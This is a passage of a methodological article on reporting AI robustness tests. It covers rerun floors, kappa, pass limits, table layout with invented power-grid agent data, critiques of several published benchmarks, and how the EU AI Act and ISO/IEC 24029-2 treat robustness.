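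Testers can avoid part of this problem by also rerunning the perturbed system and subtracting the average of the two floors. They should also count the changes in each direction separately. If the perturbation has no effect, the two runs are interchangeable, so changes from no to yes should be about as common as changes from yes to no. McNemar's test checks whether the difference between the two counts is larger than chance would explain. It needs only one run of each case in each condition, although it can miss opposite effects that cancel across cases.

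### Why not report a multiple of the floor?

A ratio such as "the perturbation changed three times as many actions as a rerun" is easy to understand, but its denominator is the floor, which is often tiny and uncertain. Low baselines cause the same problem for percentages. Three times the floor is 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard and 15.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ignoring every effect below three times the floor would mean counting a trivial effect on Haiku and missing a 10-point effect on Sonnet.

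The multiple also depends heavily on which reruns are used as the floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that one form of compression changed 51 of 2,400 answers. Restarting that compressed model changed 5, which gives a multiple of 10.2. Restarting the noisiest version of the same original model changed 20, which gives 2.55. Restarting versions that ran on another server program never changed an answer, so using those restarts as the floor leaves the multiple undefined.

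They recommend reporting the ratio and naming the floor used to calculate it. But the difference between the action-change rate and the floor is more stable than the ratio, and it works when the floor is zero. In their example, the difference is 1.9 points with the smaller floor and 1.3 points with the larger one. If both rates are printed beside the difference, readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

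### Does comparing a judge with itself remove the noise?

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how spelling mistakes, slang and missing punctuation affect judges of social bias. Each of the 3,822 texts involved two people and a stereotype. One, for example, concerned which of two tired employees lacked stamina. Four judge models decided whether each text supported one person, the other, or neither. The researchers compared each judge's decision on the altered text with its decision on the clean text. They acknowledge that judges are inconsistent even on clean text, but argue that this comparison "factors out that instability".

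Comparing each judge with its own decisions on clean texts removes lasting differences between judges. For example, Llama 3.1 8B favors the second person even on clean texts, and comparing it with another judge would count this preference as an effect of the spelling mistakes. But the comparison doesn't remove random variation, because each clean decision comes from a single run. If a judge's decision changes between runs on 2% of clean texts, roughly that 2% will also appear in its change rate on altered texts. Removing this variation requires a second run on the clean texts, which the study doesn't report.

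The missing floor matters most for GPT-5.4. Its change rate was between 1.7% and 2.1% under all five kinds of alteration at the realistic level, although the mildest altered 16% of the words and the strongest 47%. Under the strongest kind, GPT-5.4 went from neutral to taking a side 28 times and from taking a side to neutral 38 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A floor of about 2% would produce the same pattern. The study ranks GPT-5.4 as less robust than Gemma 4 12B, which changed 0.7% to 1.8% of its decisions, but a difference in their floors could also explain that gap.

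The main finding about Llama doesn't have this weakness. With spelling mistakes at the same level, Llama went from neutral to taking a side 240 times and the other way only twice. Random variation between interchangeable runs would have produced similar numbers in both directions. The researchers also ran Llama themselves without random sampling, so its floor is probably low.

### Agreement expected by chance

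Another comparison is with the agreement two systems would reach if each chose actions at random with its usual frequencies. This agreement can be high when one action dominates. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) tested advice for 800 university students and used a reference policy that recommended doing nothing for 70.1% of them. Two advisers who each recommended doing nothing for a random 70.1% of students would agree on whether to act 58% of the time.

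Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. For example, Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of questions, but kappa was only 0.51.

Now take a grid agent that waits at most steps. Over 1,000 steps, it acts 20 times without a perturbation and 20 times with it:

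| | Waits with the perturbation | Acts with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Waits without it | 965 | 15 |
| Acts without it | 15 | 5 |

The agent makes the same choice between waiting and acting at 970 of 1,000 steps, so the action-change rate is only 3%. But random timing would give 96.08% agreement (0.98² + 0.02²), so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. This low value reflects a real problem, because the agent acts at only 5 of the 20 steps where it usually acts.

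Kappa doesn't show whether the perturbation is responsible for the change in timing. If two unperturbed runs also have a kappa of 0.23, the agent's timing was just as erratic without the perturbation, so testers should also calculate kappa between unperturbed runs. When one action dominates, kappa is sensitive to small changes because its denominator is small. If the agent kept 6 of its 20 usual moments instead of 5, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.29, and if it always waited in both runs, kappa would be undefined. For rare actions, the four counts in the table are more informative than any single number.

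### When the action ought to change

The perturbations in the grid study by Tjhay and colleagues falsified the agent's data but didn't change the grid, so the right action stayed the same and fewer action changes were better. If a power line really fails, though, an agent that carries on as before may cause a blackout.

For such tests, testers need to decide beforehand which change is correct. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edits the cases it gives to language models, for example by making the possible harm more severe or more likely, and reports how often the decision moves in the direction specified in advance. The ideal result is 100%. The study used at most 45 cases per edit and picked cases that were likely to be sensitive to it, so its rates don't describe typical cases.

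The rerun floor still matters here because some decisions would move in the expected direction even without the edit. Testers can count these moves by running the unedited cases twice and comparing the results.

It is best to run both kinds of test. Suppose that false readings change 2% of agent A's decisions and 1% of agent B's, while A switches to the correct action after 90% of real line failures and B after 20%. B looks more robust if testers count only unwanted changes, but it misses most real failures. An agent that never changes its action would have no unwanted changes and would miss every real failure that requires a new action.

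### A limit set in advance

Someone who has to approve or reject a system needs a limit as well as a floor. Rane allows an excess of at most 0.5 percentage points. A setting passes if the upper end of the margin of error is no higher than 0.5, fails if the lower end is above 0.5, and is otherwise inconclusive. Without the inconclusive category, a tester could pass almost any system by running a test too small to detect a problem. With the ordinary routines, two of the seven settings passed and five were inconclusive, so even 3,380 tasks were too few to settle most cases. The less precise memory format failed.

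A limit on the raw change rate is less suitable. With a 5% limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail on Arena-Hard without any perturbation, because its floor there is 5.16%.

The limit should also reflect what a change means in practice. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) tests software that ranks 100 candidates for each job, and counts a change when a candidate moves into or out of the top ten. All nine of its tests passed a limit of 5%, with rates between 1.6% and 3.2%. But each candidate who drops out is replaced by another, which counts as two changes, so a rate of 3.2% means that about 16% of the top ten lost their place, and a rate of 5% would mean that a quarter did. An employer who interviews only the top ten would probably want a stricter limit, or one based on the share of the top ten who drop out.

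## How should a robustness table be laid out?

A robustness table works best in two panels, one for metrics with a usable baseline and one for metrics that compare two sets of choices. The example below uses invented data for an agent that manages a small power grid. A tester runs it on 200 scenarios of up to 1,000 steps, each three times with correct data and three times with false values in 20% of the sensor readings. An episode succeeds if the grid is still running at the end.

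### The misleading version

| Metric | Percentage of baseline |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 85% |
| Steps survived | 90% |
| Reward | −50% |
| Cost per task | 125% |
| Unchanged actions | 95% |

A reader could draw a wrong conclusion from every line:

- The 85% looks like the share of episodes that succeed despite the false readings. The real share is 68%, because the baseline was 80%.
- The 90% suggests that the grid runs for 90% of the average episode. It runs for 810 of 1,000 steps, down from 900.
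- The −50% suggests that the agent lost all of its ability and more. Its reward fell from 40 to −20 points. If the designer had added 200 points to every episode, the same behavior would have given 75%.
- The 125% looks like the best result in the table, but it means that the agent became more expensive.
- The 95% suggests that the false readings hardly affected the agent's decisions. The tester used unchanged actions because the action-change rate has a baseline of zero, and 95% doesn't show whether the other 5% did any harm.

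The five lines average 69%. If the agent's cost rose further, to 150% of normal, the average would rise to 74%.

### Panel one: metrics with a baseline

| Metric and unit | Better | Unperturbed | Perturbed | Runs per condition | Absolute drop (95% interval) | Percentage of baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, % of episodes | Higher | 80 | 68 | 600 | 12 points (7 to 17) | 85% (79 to 91) |
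| Steps survived, out of 1,000 | Higher | 900 | 810 | 600 | 90 steps (55 to 125) | 90% (86 to 94) |
| Reward, points | Higher | 40 | −20 | 600 | 60 points (46 to 74) | None |
| Cost per task, euros | Lower | 36 | 45 | 600 | −€9 (−11 to −7) | 125% (119 to 131) |

Each column has a purpose:

- The unit shows whether a drop of 12 means percentage points, steps or euros.
- The direction keeps readers from mistaking a higher cost for an improvement.
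- The two raw values let readers calculate other measures, such as the rise in failures from 20% to 32%. The Robust Detection Benchmark requires both for the same reason.
- The number of runs helps readers judge how much luck could affect the result. It matters most when it differs between rows, as it does if a metric covers only successful episodes.
- The absolute drop gives the loss in a unit that the user can act on, and its interval shows how large or small the loss could plausibly be.
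- The percentage shows how much of the normal result remains, so it appears only where zero means none of the quantity and the baseline is clearly positive.

The tester could still report reward as a percentage by measuring it from the score of an agent that does nothing. If that score is −60, the tested agent's advantage over doing nothing falls from 100 points to 40, so the agent keeps 40% of its advantage. This calculation requires the tester to score all 1,000 steps of every episode.

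Cost per task can mislead because the agent stops spending money when the grid fails, so early blackouts make the agent look cheaper. Cost per 1,000 steps survived rises from €40.00 to €55.56, an increase of 39%, compared with 25% for cost per task. A careful tester would add this measure as another row.

### Panel two: changed actions

To count changed actions, the tester takes 180,000 states from unperturbed episodes. In each state, the agent chooses an action once with correct data and once with false readings. Because the agent chooses partly at random, it also chooses a second time with correct data. The rerun floor is how often its two choices with correct data differ.

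| False readings | Changes per 1,000 decisions | How states were matched | Rerun floor | Excess (95% interval) | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | Same state | 20 | 3 (2 to 4) | 12% |
| 10% | 28 | Same state | 20 | 8 (6 to 10) | 16% |
| 20% | 50 | Same state | 20 | 30 (26 to 34) | 30% |
| 40% | 85 | Same state | 20 | 65 (58 to 72) | 44% |

The columns of this panel have different purposes:

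- Counting changes per 1,000 decisions keeps long episodes from looking more disrupted than short ones.
- The matching method shows whether the changes are direct effects of the false readings or could also come from earlier differences between two episodes.
- The rerun floor shows how many changes to expect without a perturbation.
- The excess estimates how many changes the perturbation added.
- The share that did harm separates swaps between equally good actions from real mistakes.

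To find the harmful changes, the tester continues a random sample of episodes with each of the two actions and compares the final rewards. Some of the random changes in a plain rerun are harmful too, so the tester subtracts them. If a plain rerun changes 20 of every 1,000 decisions and 10% of those changes are harmful, it produces 2 harmful changes. If 50 decisions per 1,000 change when 20% of readings are false, and 30% of those changes are harmful, there are 15. The false readings therefore add about 13 harmful changes per 1,000 decisions.

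### How to draw it

In panel one, each metric should have its own small chart with its own unit on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows the strength of the perturbation, starting with the unperturbed result at zero. The vertical axis should start at zero for success, steps and cost. For reward, it has to extend below zero, with one line at zero and another at −60 for the agent that does nothing.

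Panel two needs a vertical axis that starts at zero and a line at the rerun floor of 20 changes per 1,000 decisions. It should have no 100% line, since its metric has no baseline. It also shouldn't share an axis with panel one, because readers would then compare the heights of unrelated quantities.

A curve over perturbation strength is much more informative than one average. Here are success rates for the example agent and another invented agent:

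| False readings | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Average with false readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example agent | 80% | 79% | 77% | 68% | 36% | 65% |
| Other agent | 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% | 56% | 65% |

The average doesn't help an operator choose between the two agents. An operator should prefer the example agent if their sensors rarely give more than 10% false readings, and the other agent if they expect a major sensor failure.

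Averaging over different kinds of perturbation has the same drawback. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six models that control a simulated robot arm. One of them, UniVLA, succeeded in 93.9% of runs without perturbation. At the highest of three perturbation strengths, it succeeded in 3.8% of runs when the camera moved and 88.8% when the lighting changed, so the average of 46.3% is far from both rates.

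Their test also shows how to choose a scale for the horizontal axis. They measured most changes in multiples of a fixed unit and doubled the size at each level. For the robot's starting position, they based the unit on the spacing between the benchmark's own starting positions. They couldn't measure wording changes this way, so they used three categories, from new vocabulary to rewritten sentences. A chart should show such categories as separate points, because a line between them would suggest intermediate strengths that nobody defined.

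Panel two can be a map of where an agent is vulnerable. Tjhay and colleagues colored each reading on a diagram of their grid by how often disturbing it changed the agent's action. The power lines and the load at one substation stood out. An engineer could use such a map to decide which sensors to protect.

### What published reports leave out

The chart by Tjhay and colleagues gives only percentages, so readers can't tell how long the undisturbed agent survived or how much reward it earned. Their table of changed actions doesn't show how many actions change when the undisturbed run is repeated, or how many of the changes did harm.

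They also give no intervals, which makes some of their other results hard to interpret. For example, as random faults became more frequent, the area between the perturbed and unperturbed reward curves went from 47 to 146, 55, 111 and 78 per 1,000 steps. More frequent faults seem unlikely to do so much less damage at some levels, so noise may explain much of the pattern.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports success rates both with and without perturbation. It tested language-model agents on 20 tasks in areas such as travel booking and customer support. When the requests were reworded, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.88% to 88.12%. The paper calls this an "8.8% decline", but the drop is 8.8 percentage points, or 9.0% of the baseline. The two figures are similar only because the baseline is close to 100%.

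The scores match 155 and 141 successes in 160 episodes. A rough 95% interval for the drop is 3 to 14 points, which doesn't account for the episodes coming from only 20 tasks. The episode counts also imply that half of the runs without rewording had deliberate tool faults. If so, 96.88% is a baseline for the rewording but not for an undisturbed agent.

Gupta reports that GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini but doesn't give either cost in money, so a buyer can't tell whether the difference is a few cents or hundreds of dollars.

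*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models with confusing user instructions and faulty tool results. It ran each task four times and reports the scores with and without these disturbances. Its main result is an average accuracy drop of 20.8%, but it doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points.

On VitaBench, one of the benchmarks, the reported decline is 24.1%. This must be a relative decline, because the models' average score fell by only 8 to 10 points, from about 41% normally to 32% with faulty tools and 33% with confusing instructions. Someone who mistook the 24.1% for points would think the average fell from 41% to 17%.

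The standard deviations beside the scores show how much results varied between runs, but they don't give an interval for the drop. The main results also include only one strength of each disturbance, so readers can't see where performance starts to fall.

Sawada and Kasahara come closest to a complete report. They ran every model from the same 400 starting states, with each of six perturbations alone and with all six together. They give intervals that account for runs belonging to the same task, and they count changes in both directions. At the mildest strength, 16.5% of UniVLA's starting states succeeded under each perturbation alone but failed under the combination. In another 12.5%, at least one perturbation alone caused a failure but the combination didn't. The net difference was only 4 points, with an interval that included zero, although 29% of the outcomes changed.

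Their report lacks a rerun floor for individual outcomes. Three of the models choose partly at random, and for these the researchers repeated the whole perturbed test. The rates of change were similar both times, but random variation could produce similar rates twice. They could measure the floor by comparing each case in the first perturbed test with the same case in the repeat. Their overview of single perturbations also shows losses relative to the unperturbed score instead of raw success rates, although they publish the outcome of every run.

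| Report | Both raw values | Intervals | Strengths tested | Changed choices or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjhay and colleagues | No | No | Five for random faults | Actions, without a rerun floor |
| Gupta | Yes | No | Two for rewording | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Standard deviations only | One | No |
| Sawada and Kasahara | For some results | Yes | Three | Outcomes, without a rerun floor |

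Using standard formulas can lead to some of these omissions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, lists Rabanser and colleagues' capped ratios. A tester who publishes only those ratios leaves out the raw accuracies.

The survey also lists worst-case success, the share of tasks an agent completes under every perturbation tested. This would be a useful extra row in panel one, but it needs a fair baseline. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing any task and five perturbations have no effect, it will still complete only 59% of tasks all five times (0.9⁵). The baseline should therefore be the share of tasks it completes in every one of five unperturbed runs, not its ordinary success rate.

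### What the AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2 require

The text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, supports the grid study's statement that the Act has no detailed method for assessing robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also resist attacks and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article sets no robustness metric or threshold. It requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but it has no such requirement for robustness metrics.

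Instead, the article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) wrote their legal and technical analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, partly to inform that work.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include some systems for electricity supply. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows the new dates, and the general requirement is unchanged.

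Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant only to optimize performance. Whether a grid agent counts as high-risk may therefore depend on whether its provider intends it to prevent danger or only to make the grid more efficient.

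The grid study also refers to ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on proving robustness mathematically. The standard defines stability as how much a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Reachability concerns whether an agent can get into a given set of states, such as a blackout or a completed task.

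Tjhay and colleagues link changed actions to stability and steps survived to reachability. They say the standard lacks performance metrics for these properties, which is somewhat too strong, because the standard expresses reachability in an environment with random events as the probability of reaching the chosen states. In the invented example, the estimated probability of a blackout rises from 20% to 32%. But the standard's definitions of the two properties don't prescribe an action-change rate, a percentage of baseline or a pass mark.

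The standard's stability requirement is also stricter than a low action-change rate. A stability criterion must hold for every input in a stated range, not just the tested examples. One changed action disproves the claim that an agent never changes its choice within that range, but a sample cannot prove the claim, however many actions stay unchanged. The small distortions in the grid study changed only 1.7 actions per 1,000 steps, which still rules out perfect stability against these distortions.

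The standard requires anyone who states a stability criterion to specify the range of inputs, the possible outputs and the property they expect to hold. Comparisons between networks must use the same task, range and objective. Testers could give the input range, outputs and expected property in the caption of panel two, for example "up to 20% false readings, all switching actions, same action expected".

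ISO lists the August 2023 edition in its catalogue. In July 2026, the European Union still described the standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act as delayed.
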